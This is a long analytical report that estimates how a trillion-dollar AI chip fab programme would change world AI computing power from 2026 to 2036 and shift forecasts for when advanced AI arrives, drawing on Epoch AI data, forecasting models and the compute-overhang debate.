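| Use of the chips | Data centres and power under contract for the years of delivery | Targets in gigawatts |

The third row deserves the most attention in late 2026. According to Finance.ua, Meta has announced plans to issue $95 billion of securities with backing from the AI chip suppliers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. Such an arrangement raises real money, but if Meta couldn't pay, its suppliers would lose sales and face losses on the guarantees at the same time.

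By these tests, Terafab's first phase looks affordable, but its later phases are not yet funded. Its reported plan implies enough chips for 49 gigawatts of data centres a year, which would cost about $2.5 trillion a year at Patel's price. That is nearly nine times what SpaceX plans to spend on Colossus in 2027. The cost would be somewhat lower because some of the chips would go into Tesla's cars and robots. SpaceX and Tesla would still have to sell most of the output to other companies, and no contracts for such sales are public. A deal with TSMC could therefore help as much by bringing in customers as by providing skill at running fabs.

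## Convert new factories into additional AI computing power, year by year

The example programme would ship its first processors between late 2029 and 2034, when the world will have far more AI chips than it has now. Estimating its contribution therefore requires forecasting other producers' output as well as its own.

1. Estimate how many gigawatts of chips the fabs complete in each calendar year, allowing for the ramp.
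2. Multiply by the computing power per gigawatt of that year's chips.
3. Add the result to the stock of chips already in service, and subtract the chips that owners retire.
4. Do the same for the baseline, the world without the programme.
5. Subtract any chips that other companies can no longer make because the programme took their machines.
6. Divide what remains among companies, and then among training, experiments and serving users.

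### The stock at the end of 2026

By the end of 2025, chip designers had sold AI chips equal to about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 16 million of these were running if installation takes one quarter, or 12 million if it takes two. Epoch AI estimates that running all of them at full load would take about 30 gigawatts, including cooling, networking and the rest of the data centre.

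These H100-equivalents compare chips by their speed with 8-bit numbers, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains. An H100 does about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second, twice its 16-bit speed. Most of the underlying estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5, and they omit the smaller chip designers.

Published growth rates for AI computing power measure different things. The stock tripled during 2025. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to a November 2026 headline in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

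These figures are roughly consistent. If the stock tripled to 20 million in 2025, about 13 million were added that year. Adding 2.5 times as many in 2026, or about 33 million, would bring the stock to about 53 million at the end of the year, 2.7 times its size a year earlier. Growth may already be slowing further, but Epoch AI finds that the slowdown is not statistically significant, and its data did not yet include any sales of Nvidia's Rubin.

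OpenAI is the best guide for converting gigawatts into computing power, because it has disclosed the power capacity of its data centres. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 supported about 1.74 million H100-equivalents. If cooling and losses add 25% to the power the servers use, the middle of Patel's range, that is about 1.15 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt of servers.

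The performance per watt of AI supercomputers has risen 34% a year, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). At that pace, a gigawatt of new chips provides about 1.5 million H100-equivalents in 2026, 5 million in 2030 and 29 million in 2036. The 33 million H100-equivalents sold in 2026 therefore come to about 22 gigawatts, close to the 20 gigawatts of chips a year that the world was making when Terafab launched.

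Growth of 2.5 times a year is therefore a 1.34-fold gain in efficiency multiplied by a 1.87-fold gain in gigawatts produced. A fab programme can change only the production part. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025 to support a scenario of rapid AI progress, split growth similarly, into 1.35 for efficiency and 1.65 for production. It projected a world stock of 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, which now looks slightly low.

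### How long the trend can last

If production keeps growing by a factor of 1.87 a year, the world will make 40 gigawatts of chips in 2027, 75 in 2028, 141 in 2029 and 262 in 2030. At Patel's rate of three and a half EUV machines per gigawatt, the 2029 output would require more than 90% of all the EUV machines installed by then, and the 2030 output would require more machines than will exist. Even with the most favourable ceiling calculated earlier, 470 gigawatts a year, production on this trend would exceed the limit in 2031. In 2036 the trend would require 11,000 gigawatts of new chips, which would draw about three times as much electricity as the world now uses.

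Extending the recent trend to 2036 would therefore give a useless baseline, so the one below follows it only through 2027. From 2028, it limits AI chip output to what half of the EUV machines installed at the start of each year can support, and it assumes that ASML's output levels off at 110 machines a year. Half is a cautious assumption, because AI chips would already use about 41% of EUV capacity in 2027. The stock of AI computing power grows by a factor of 2.2 in 2028, 1.8 in 2030 and about 1.5 a year from 2033.

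This baseline still assumes that customers pay for everything the fabs can make. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre costs $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, less than Patel's $50 billion. Even at the lower figure, the baseline's chips would need $2.3 trillion of data centres in 2028 and $3.5 trillion in 2030. If spending stalled at the 2027 level of about $1.5 trillion, the existing chipmakers could meet the demand themselves, and the programme's fabs would mostly take customers from them.

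#### What Epoch AI projected in 2024

In 2024 Epoch AI examined whether power, chip manufacturing, data and the delays inside very large computations would allow the largest training runs to keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. It estimated chip supply from manufacturers' expansion plans and expected efficiency gains, then set aside chips for competing AI companies and for serving users. It concluded that about 100 million H100-equivalents could be available for one training run, with a range of 20 million to 400 million. That many chips would be enough for a run of 9 × 10^29 FLOP, but power would limit the run to about 2 × 10^29.

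Supply has so far kept up with that projection. In the baseline here, the world has about a billion H100-equivalents at the end of 2030, so a company with a tenth of them would have 100 million. A training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need only about 20 million, running for 150 days at 40% of full speed. OpenAI had 1.7 million in total at the end of 2025, about a twelfth of what that run would need.

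The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and training compute at the frontier has grown about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a run 400 times larger would come in 2029. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise judged that chip supply was unlikely to stop the trend before 2030. Both conclusions could hold despite a slowdown in total chip production from 2028, because a leading company can increase its share of the world's chips for several years. They are of little use for predicting the 2030s, when most of the programme's chips would arrive.

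### The programme's output beside the baseline

The table uses the middle case, in which the first AI processors ship late in 2031 and the fabs reach full output in the second half of 2033. The programme gets a quarter of ASML's machines from 2027. Its fabs make on average a third of the chips those machines could support in 2032, and four fifths in 2033. The baseline and the programme use equally efficient chips, and owners retire chips after five years.

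The last column shows how long the baseline would take to grow by the same percentage:

months = 12 × ln(1 + programme's share) ÷ ln(growth of the baseline over the following year, as a multiple)

| Year | Baseline output, GW | Baseline stock at year's end, million H100-equivalents | Programme output, GW | Programme's chips in service, million H100-equivalents | Share of baseline stock | Months of baseline growth |
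|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 22 | 53 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 2027 | 40 | 137 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 2028 | 61 | 303 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 2029 | 76 | 581 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 2030 | 92 | 1,030 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 2031 | 108 | 1,710 | Under 1 | About 1 | Under 0.1% | 0 |
| 2032 | 124 | 2,730 | 13 | 110 | 4% | 1 |
| 2033 | 139 | 4,230 | 36 | 550 | 13% | 3 |
| 2034 | 155 | 6,430 | 53 | 1,400 | 22% | 6 |
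| 2035 | 171 | 9,630 | 61 | 2,710 | 28% | 8 |
| 2036 | 186 | 14,280 | 69 | 4,690 | 33% | 9 |

By the end of 2036, the programme would put the world's computing power nine months ahead of the baseline. Nine months is the most the programme could gain with a quarter of ASML's machines, because the table does not yet subtract the chips other companies would have made with them.

The programme's 4.7 billion H100-equivalents in 2036 are equal to 33% of the stock in that year. This is the right comparison because it accounts for the better chips everyone else would have too. Those 4.7 billion are also nearly 90 times everything sold by the end of 2026, but most of that multiple comes from ten years of improvement in chips.

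It is also useful to express the increase in months of growth, because the same percentage means less when growth is fast. An extra 33% equals nine months of growth in 2036, but less than four months at the 2026 growth rate.

The percentages are less sensitive to the chips' lifetime than the totals. Epoch AI gives a typical lifespan of three to six years for Nvidia's chips. If owners retired chips after three years, the baseline stock in 2036 would be about a fifth smaller, but the programme's share would rise only from 33% to 36%, because recent chips make up most of both the baseline stock and the programme's. The share of EUV machines that the baseline assigns to AI matters more. If it were three quarters instead of half, the programme's share would fall by about a third.

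Terafab's reported wafer plan implies 49 gigawatts a year. By the same comparison, that would be about 40% of the baseline's output in 2032, if Terafab reached it that early.

### Subtract the chips that the same machines would have made

The baseline already includes ASML's planned production. If the programme buys a quarter of it, TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix and other chipmakers get fewer machines and make fewer chips. The baseline assumes that half of the machines the programme buys would have made AI chips anyway, so the output of that half has to be subtracted from the programme's total.

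The next table shows the effect on the world's stock, as a percentage of the baseline. "Before subtraction" counts all the programme's chips, which would be right only if ASML built the programme's machines in addition to those it already planned. The fast case assumes the fabs run at a little over half their possible output in 2030. The slow case has the same gradual ramp as the middle case, but three years later.

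| Case | Measure | End of 2030 | End of 2033 | End of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Before subtraction | +6% | +27% | +35% |
| Fast | After subtraction | −3% | +12% | +18% |
| Middle | Before subtraction | 0% | +13% | +33% |
| Middle | After subtraction | −9% | −2% | +15% |
| Slow | Before subtraction | 0% | 0% | +14% |
| Slow | After subtraction | −9% | −15% | −3% |

In the middle case, the programme adds about four months of growth in AI computing power by the end of 2036 instead of nine. Before that, it leaves the world with less computing power than it would otherwise have had, because its machines sit unused while its fabs are unfinished. In the slow case, this is still true in 2036.

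A sensible owner would avoid part of this loss by letting other chipmakers take the early machines, but its own fabs would then open with fewer machines. An analyst should also credit the programme with all the extra machines that exist only because it funded new production lines.

The remaining gain comes from machines that would otherwise have made chips for phones, PCs and other products. If AI companies would have outbid other buyers for all of that capacity anyway, even the 15% gain disappears.

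### Does the programme beat the trend or help to sustain it?

On these figures, the programme would supply a small part of the extra chips needed to sustain the trend. In 2030 the trend requires 262 gigawatts of chips and the baseline provides 92. The programme's fast case supplies about 12 of the missing 170 gigawatts. Closing the whole gap would take nearly 600 more EUV machines and, at the prices used earlier, another $1.6 trillion to $2.3 trillion of fabs. Those fabs would have to be running by the start of 2030.

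The programme raises growth above a slowing baseline for a few years. In the middle case, before subtracting displaced chips, the world's stock grows 1.68 times in 2033 instead of 1.55. In the fast case it grows 1.81 times in 2031 instead of 1.67. Both rates are well below the recent 2.6 times a year, so growth still slows, but slightly less than it would without the programme.

Epoch AI similarly estimates that longer lead times would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035. The estimate starts from OpenAI's computing hardware, which was worth over $15 billion in 2025 and growing about 2.2-fold a year. Lead times hardly matter at smaller scales, since renting chips takes almost no time and buying tens of thousands takes about half a year. A single company may need new fabs only once it wants around $300 billion of computing power.

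The estimate concerns one company's hardware, so it does not imply a five-year delay to world supply. It is also uncertain. Epoch AI thought lead times might lengthen only half as much, and noted that xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years is typical. OpenAI has also grown faster than the trend the estimate starts from, and expects to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, triple what it spent in 2025.

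Committing $1 trillion at once would remove the pauses between rounds of investment, but in the middle case the first chips would still arrive after 2030. The programme could therefore shorten the delay but not eliminate it.

The leading AI companies will also feel the need for new fabs more suddenly than the rest of the industry, because they have been growing by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the computing power in operation at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and quadruple their computing power each year while the world's triples, their share reaches 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. After that, they can grow no faster than total production. On this baseline, the world's computing power would by then be growing less than 1.8 times a year, and the companies would need new fabs just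 to keep their own growth from slowing further.

### Who gets the chips, and what they use them for

A new fab's output goes to many buyers. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% early in 2024. They rent much of it to others, so ownership says little about who trains the most capable models. Epoch AI gives these estimates of use in December 2025:

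| Developer | H100-equivalents used | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The medians add up to 6.1 million, about 38% of the 16 million that were probably running. The rest went to smaller developers and to uses such as recommendation systems, image and video models, and scientific work.

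Even a leading company uses only part of its chips for training. OpenAI split its computing in 2025 roughly evenly between serving users and research and development, and in 2024 most of the research share went to experiments rather than final training runs. Suppose a company receives 15% of the programme's chips, gives half of them to research, and uses a quarter of those for its largest training run. That run would use less than 2% of the programme's chips. The quarter is an illustration, but under any plausible split, counting the programme's whole output as training compute would greatly overestimate the compute available for training.

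If the shares stay the same, training compute rises by the same percentage as the total stock, but the shares may well change. According to a May 2026 summary in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models process, is growing much faster than supply. Serving could therefore absorb more than half of the new chips. But chips and software have improved especially quickly for some kinds of serving, which might free some chips for research. Epoch AI reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6 times.

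The effect could be much larger for a company that keeps the whole output. A developer with 10% to 15% of the baseline stock at the end of 2034 would have 640 million to 960 million H100-equivalents. Adding all 1.4 billion from the programme's middle case would multiply its computing power by 2.5 to 3.2, while the world's total would rise by at most 22%. Anyone assessing Terafab should therefore ask what share of its chips SpaceX and Tesla would keep for their own AI rather than sell.

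## Estimate the effect on when advanced AI arrives

New fabs take until the early 2030s to deliver chips, while some forecasters expect AI to overtake human researchers in 2027. If both dates are right, a fab programme that starts in January 2027 is too late to bring that moment forward. This argument for ignoring chip plans when forecasting AI depends on three premises:

1. The programme's chips come into use only after a certain date.
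2. AI reaches the milestone in question before that date.
3. The programme affects AI only through its chips.

The delivery date is the easiest part of the estimate to defend. The $1 trillion example programme ships its first AI processors in late 2029 in the fast case, in the second half of 2031 in the middle case and in 2034 in the slow case. Data centres then need three to six months to install the chips, and a long training run takes about five more. So even in the fast case, no model trained on the programme's chips would be ready before about the middle of 2030. In that case, the programme would also make few chips at first, about 12 gigawatts in 2030, compared with 92 gigawatts from other producers.

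Whether AI gets there first depends on whose forecast one believes, and on what "there" means.

### What forecasters expect

The shortest prominent forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote AI 2027. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) predicted that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive during 2027. On 26 July 2026, the public forecasting site Metaculus listed about 1,800 to 1,900 forecasters on each of its two main questions about general AI. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) in April and May for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

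| Source | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human team without AI | Probably in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Top-Expert-Dominating AI: better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus | Weakly general AI: one system that passes a Turing test, a school maths exam and a few other tests | August 2028 |
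| Metaculus | General AI: a harder Turing test, expert questions, programming and assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

The argument from dates holds if the AI Futures forecast is right, but fails completely if the institute's panel is right, because the fabs would have been running for more than a decade by the time advanced AI arrives. October 2032 falls in between. By then the programme would have been shipping chips for three years in the fast case and about a year in the middle case, and would not have started shipping in the slow case.

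The panel and Metaculus forecasts predate a November report on Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. That report was the evidence that changed the forecasts at AI Futures Project most. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave medians for an easier milestone, an AI for which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030. In November Lifland moved his median for the harder Superhuman AI Researcher milestone from about 2030 to 2027.

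Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is much more sceptical. He compares AI 2027 and METR's trend with OpenAI's data on its own research work. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's AI could finish 80% of the time in that work grew far more slowly than either forecast would suggest.

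The AI Futures forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, has called for a voluntary global slowdown, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. A slowdown of several years would push the milestones into the period when new fabs are delivering chips, so anyone who expects one can't use the argument from dates.

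A median also doesn't show the later part of a forecast. In AI Futures Project's August update, Brendan Halstead gave the automated coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. He has since shortened his forecasts, but the August figures still illustrate the arithmetic. Even if the programme brought every arrival after January 2035 forward by eight months, the average of his whole forecast would move by only 1.6 months (20% of eight).

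### How forecasting models use computing power

Early models treated computing power as the main factor in when advanced AI arrives. Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020) estimated how many operations it would take to train an AI able to transform the economy. Her comparisons ranged from the computation a human brain does while growing up to the computation done by every nervous system over the course of evolution, and her estimates ranged from about 10^24 to 10^41 FLOP. She then projected when someone could afford that much training, assuming that chips got cheaper, budgets grew and better algorithms halved the requirement every two to three years. Her median was around 2050.

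Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) also starts from a training requirement in FLOP, but in his model AI gradually takes over research, which speeds up both algorithms and chip design. Both models are built in a way that almost guarantees more chips will bring AI sooner. But the shift from any one programme is small compared with the uncertainty about the requirement, because a third more computing power is an eighth of one power of ten, while Cotra's range covers seventeen powers of ten.

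AI Futures Project defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Its model converts effective compute into points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points. In August the model put the highest AI score at 161, rising by 15 points a year.

The modellers still have to decide how many points a milestone needs. They prefer to base this on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated in August that AI multiplied programmers' speed by 2, that the part of this multiplier above 1 was doubling every five months, and that the automated coder would correspond to a multiplier of 20. The part above 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028.

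That short calculation doesn't include chips. In the full model, chips affect how fast effective compute grows, because more chips allow larger training runs and more experiments. The November forecasts also relied mostly on extrapolating how much AI contributes to research, and their results ranged from February 2027 to mid-2028. Chips already on order largely determine the supply over that period, so leaving out new fabs makes little difference to the forecasts. Chip supply makes a large difference to forecasts for the 2030s. In a reply about its December 2025 model, AI Futures Project said the forecast stretched far into the future partly because computing power and research staff grow more slowly in the later years.

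### A study of a compute slowdown

The most direct estimate comes from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measure AI progress by METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI completes half the time. Their model has two equations, with all growth rates on a logarithmic scale:

growth of time horizon = 0.45 × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

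growth of algorithmic efficiency = 0.95 × growth of compute for experiments

The second equation describes the long run, once algorithms have adjusted to the supply of experiments. If both kinds of compute grow at the same rate, the time horizon grows about 0.89 times as fast. Halving that rate therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues checked the first equation by comparing models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Models in each family differ in size but use nearly the same algorithms. The researchers tested whether a given percentage increase in training compute raises the time horizon by a fixed percentage. A single slope for both families explained 91% of the variation, and 95% after a correction for how efficiently each model used its training compute. The trend flattened slightly at the top. The researchers don't consider the result decisive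 because it covers only two families.

They then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. The projected arrival of AI that completes month-long tasks half the time moved from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay was seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the remaining progress falls in the slow years. METR (2026) points out that some tasks need a success rate of at least 98% to be worth automating, particularly where errors are damaging or hard to detect.

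If returns to compute diminish, as the flattening suggests they might, the delays grow. Under that assumption, an AI that can do week-long tasks was delayed by seven years instead of two. Counting researchers as well as compute made little difference, because halving compute growth still cut progress by about 45%.

The study's calendar dates are out of date because they rely on data from 2019 to 2025, when the time horizon doubled every seven months. By April 2026, AI Futures estimated a doubling time of four to four and a half months. The study's proportional relationship between growth in computing power and growth in the time horizon is more useful. The world's stock of AI computing power has recently grown about 2.6-fold a year, but in the baseline it grows only about 1.5-fold a year from 2033. If growth in the leading developers' computing power slowed equally, a doubling time of four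 months would become more than nine.

The study also assumes that labour, whether human or AI, never makes up for missing compute. That rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems that do research improve algorithms faster and faster on the same chips. Anyone who expects one soon should expect much shorter delays than the study estimates.

### Why the effect of computing power is disputed

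Most of the disagreement is about algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that better algorithms increase effective compute about 3.5-fold a year, close to an earlier estimate by other researchers. Training compute at the frontier has grown about fivefold a year. At those rates, algorithms account for 44% of progress on a logarithmic scale and compute for 56%. But the 95% confidence interval for algorithms runs from about twofold to 37-fold a year, which corresponds to a share of 29% to 69%.

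The share alone doesn't show how much extra chips would help, because researchers also need computing power to find better algorithms. Extra chips improve both algorithms and training runs if a shortage of experiments is holding back work on algorithms, but they mostly enlarge training runs if the shortage is of good ideas. Epoch AI expects slower growth in computing power to lead to fewer or smaller experiments, and therefore fewer new algorithms.

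Evidence from Anthropic supports both sides. METR investigated the company for 11 weeks for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express, scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If this is right, a company can nearly double its pace without more chips than it would have had anyway.

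Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that training is only part of a company's computing. If AI makes researchers more productive, the company has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula in which the speed of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling only labour multiplies the speed by 1.46, and doubling only compute multiplies it by 1.37. Counting the likely increase in experiments reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

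Tadepalli and METR could both be right, because METR's statement is about training runs and Tadepalli's is about experiments. Outsiders can't determine how much each mattered, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

The recent acceleration also might not last. The LessWrong comment *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that developers were rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, until it used about as much compute as the earlier stage of training. Once the two stages use similar amounts, that source of growth would end, having moved the long-term trend forward by less than a year. The METR report is evidence against this explanation because it covers a later period and attributes most of the acceleration to AI, but it doesn't rule out a one-time gain.

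### The example programme in two simple models

Suppose AI reaches a milestone at a fixed level of effective compute, and the leading developer's share of the world's chips stays the same.

In the compute-only model, capability follows the logarithm of computing power and nothing else, so extra chips bring the milestone forward by the months of baseline growth they are worth. With algorithms added, efficiency also rises 3.5-fold a year, however many chips there are. The shift is then approximately:

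months earlier = 12 × ln(1 + extra share of computing power) ÷ (ln(yearly growth of compute) + ln(3.5))

In this version, algorithms' share of progress rises from 44% today to about three quarters by the mid-2030s because computing power in the baseline grows more slowly by then.

The table uses the middle case, in which the programme gets a quarter of ASML's lithography machines. "All chips" counts every chip the programme makes. "Net chips" subtracts those that other companies would have made with the same machines. The shifts account for the programme having fewer chips at the earlier date.

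| Arrival without the programme | Compute only, all chips | Compute only, net chips | With algorithms, all chips | With algorithms, net chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| October 2032 | Under 1 month earlier | 2 months later | Under 1 month earlier | Under 1 month later |
| End of 2036 | 8 months earlier | 4 months earlier | 2 months earlier | 1 month earlier |
| 2047 | 7–10 months earlier | 4–5 months earlier | 2 months earlier | 1 month earlier |

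The last row extends the baseline by eleven years and is little better than a guess. It assumes that chips keep improving by 34% a year and that the programme stops expanding once its fabs are full. The effect hardly grows after 2036 because everyone else keeps building.

For October 2032, the fast case gives a more useful estimate. In the compute-only model, the milestone comes four months earlier with all chips, or two months earlier with net chips. Including algorithms reduces the shift to about one month or less. These figures slightly overstate the shift because they count chips as soon as they ship, ignoring the time needed to install them and train a model.

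The true effect is probably between the two models, because algorithmic progress requires some experiments. The shift for the end of 2036 is about five months with all chips and two and a half months with net chips, using the version of Whitfill and colleagues' equations that includes researchers and assuming staff keep growing 1.6-fold a year. If experiments were the only limit on algorithmic progress, the shift would return to the compute-only figures after a short delay.

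Worldwide, spending $1 trillion on fabs therefore shifts the arrival of advanced AI by months, whereas Lifland's median forecast moved by about three years in a single update. An analyst who is unsure whether a milestone falls in 2027 or 2037 will learn much more from better evidence on AI research than from a better estimate of the programme's output.

A single developer that kept all the chips, and so multiplied its computing power by 2.5 to 3.2 by the end of 2034, would gain much more. It would be two to three years ahead of its own growth path in the compute-only model, or seven to eight months ahead when the model also includes algorithms. If it was already a leading developer, the chips could bring forward the first arrival of advanced AI by much more than the table shows.

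### If chip production stops growing

Even without any shock, computing power will probably grow more slowly after about 2028 because of limits on lithography machines, lead times and spending. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also expected training compute and the number of researchers to grow more slowly, which would slow progress if AI did not help with the research. Epoch AI noted in 2025 that developers could keep enlarging training runs fivefold a year for another one or two years by giving training a larger share of their chips. Growth in the largest training runs may therefore slow later than growth in total computing power.

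The baseline already includes much of this slowdown. If sales of computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the world's stock would exceed two billion H100-equivalents at the end of 2030, but the baseline doesn't reach that level until mid-2032. Using the baseline instead of the old trend therefore delays a forecast of arrival in 2030 by about 18 months in the compute-only model, or by about five months if algorithms keep improving 3.5-fold a year despite the slowdown.

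Advanced AI would be delayed far longer if chip production stopped growing altogether. Suppose AI chip output reaches 40 gigawatts in 2027 and stays there, perhaps because investors stop funding data centres or a war disrupts the supply from Taiwan. Chips would still become more efficient, so the stock of computing power would eventually grow by about 34% a year.

| Arrival on the baseline | Delay, compute only | Delay with algorithms |
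|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | None | None |
| October 2032 | 3 years | 7 months |
| End of 2036 | 5 years | 11 months |
| 2047 | 7 years | 17 months |

These delays are several times longer than the most time the example programme could save. In the baseline, chipmakers produce 186 gigawatts of chips in 2036. Holding output at 40 gigawatts would remove almost four fifths of that year's production, while the programme would add about a third before subtracting the chips it displaces. AI timelines therefore depend more on whether TSMC, the memory makers and ASML carry out their existing plans than on whether a newcomer raises another trillion dollars.

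In the last column, algorithms improve just as fast when experiments are scarce, which makes it the most optimistic case for progress without chips. A real stall would probably cause a longer delay than that column shows, unless AI researchers could make up for the missing experiments.

### Effects before the programme makes a chip

A trillion-dollar programme would affect markets and budgets as soon as investors took it seriously, so the third premise of the argument from dates is only approximately true.

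Spending on the fabs would average about $167 billion a year from 2027 to 2032. If all of that came out of data-centre budgets, those budgets would pay for 3.3 to 4.4 fewer gigawatts of data centres a year, at $38 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt. Computing power at the end of 2027 would be 5% to 7% lower, and in the compute-only model a milestone due then would arrive about a month late. Under the shortest forecasts, a fab programme is therefore more likely to delay advanced AI slightly than to speed it up.

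Moving investment from AI companies to fabs would probably delay advanced AI by less than a month. In late 2026 AI companies are limited more by the supply of chips than by money, so if some investors funded fabs instead, other buyers would take most of the chips. The delay would be significant if investors had become reluctant and fabs and AI projects were competing for the same loans.

Established chipmakers might also build less if they expected the programme to cause a glut. If they made 10% fewer AI chips in 2029 and 2030, the world's stock would be about 7% smaller at the end of 2030, a loss of nearly two months of growth. AI companies that expected cheap chips in the 2030s might sign fewer long contracts now, which would give chipmakers another reason to build less.

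Expectations could also have the opposite effect. A firm order with advance payment might persuade ASML and Zeiss to build production lines they would otherwise have put off, and other chipmakers could use some of the extra machines before the programme's own fabs were ready. AI companies might also start larger projects if they were confident of getting chips for them later. Nobody has good data on how strongly companies would react, but an analyst can watch for changes in orders and investment plans as soon as a programme signs its first contracts.

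## Estimate the effect on how fast AI advances once it can do AI research

If AI takes over AI research in 2027, as in the shortest forecasts, the $1 trillion example programme will come too late to affect when that happens, but it could still affect how fast AI advances afterwards. Today, more chips let the same researchers run more experiments. Once AI does the research, more chips will also mean more researchers, because each AI researcher is a copy of a model running on some of those chips.

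Under Tadepalli's formula for the speed of software progress, labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, the programme's chips speed up progress more than twice as much once AI does all the research. By the end of 2036 the programme adds at most a third to the world's AI computing power. With a fixed human staff, a third more compute speeds up software progress by 14%. If AI does all the research, labour and compute both grow by a third, and so does the speed. With the programme's net figure of 15%, which subtracts the chips it displaces, the speedups are 6% and 15%.

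Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training it. In *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Barnett (2026) puts the number of chips at 10,000 or 100,000 for training and only a few for running the finished model. If one copy needs eight chips, the chips that trained the model could run 1,250 to 12,500 copies as soon as training ends.

### The compute-overhang argument

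A compute overhang is computing power that already exists when a new capability appears, so its owner can immediately use the capability at large scale. The term became important to chip plans because of an essay Altman wrote in February 2023, a year before the reports of his $7 trillion plan.

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI generally smarter than humans. It calls a slower takeoff, meaning a slower advance from the first AGI to much more powerful systems, "easier to make safe". In a passage reproduced in the LessWrong discussion *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman wrote that "many of us" at OpenAI thought it safest for AGI to arrive soon and then advance slowly. They thought an early arrival was more likely to bring "a slower takeoff due to less of a compute overhang".

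If the first AGI needs nearly all the computing power its developer can get, the developer can't quickly run many more copies or train a much larger successor. Chips become cheaper and more plentiful every year, so if the first AGI arrives ten years later, it may need only a small part of the computing power that exists by then.

The day after the Wall Street Journal's report, Lovely argued in *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* that Altman's chip plan "would increase the compute overhang that he claimed to worry about", and that it would probably both bring AGI sooner and speed up progress afterward.

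The two texts don't strictly contradict each other, because Altman's essay was about when AGI should arrive and didn't call for making fewer chips. But he wanted AGI to arrive early because he thought less spare computing power would be safer, and that reason counts against adding to the supply. He also wrote that leading developers might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of compute used for new models, which is hard to reconcile with spending trillions on fabs.

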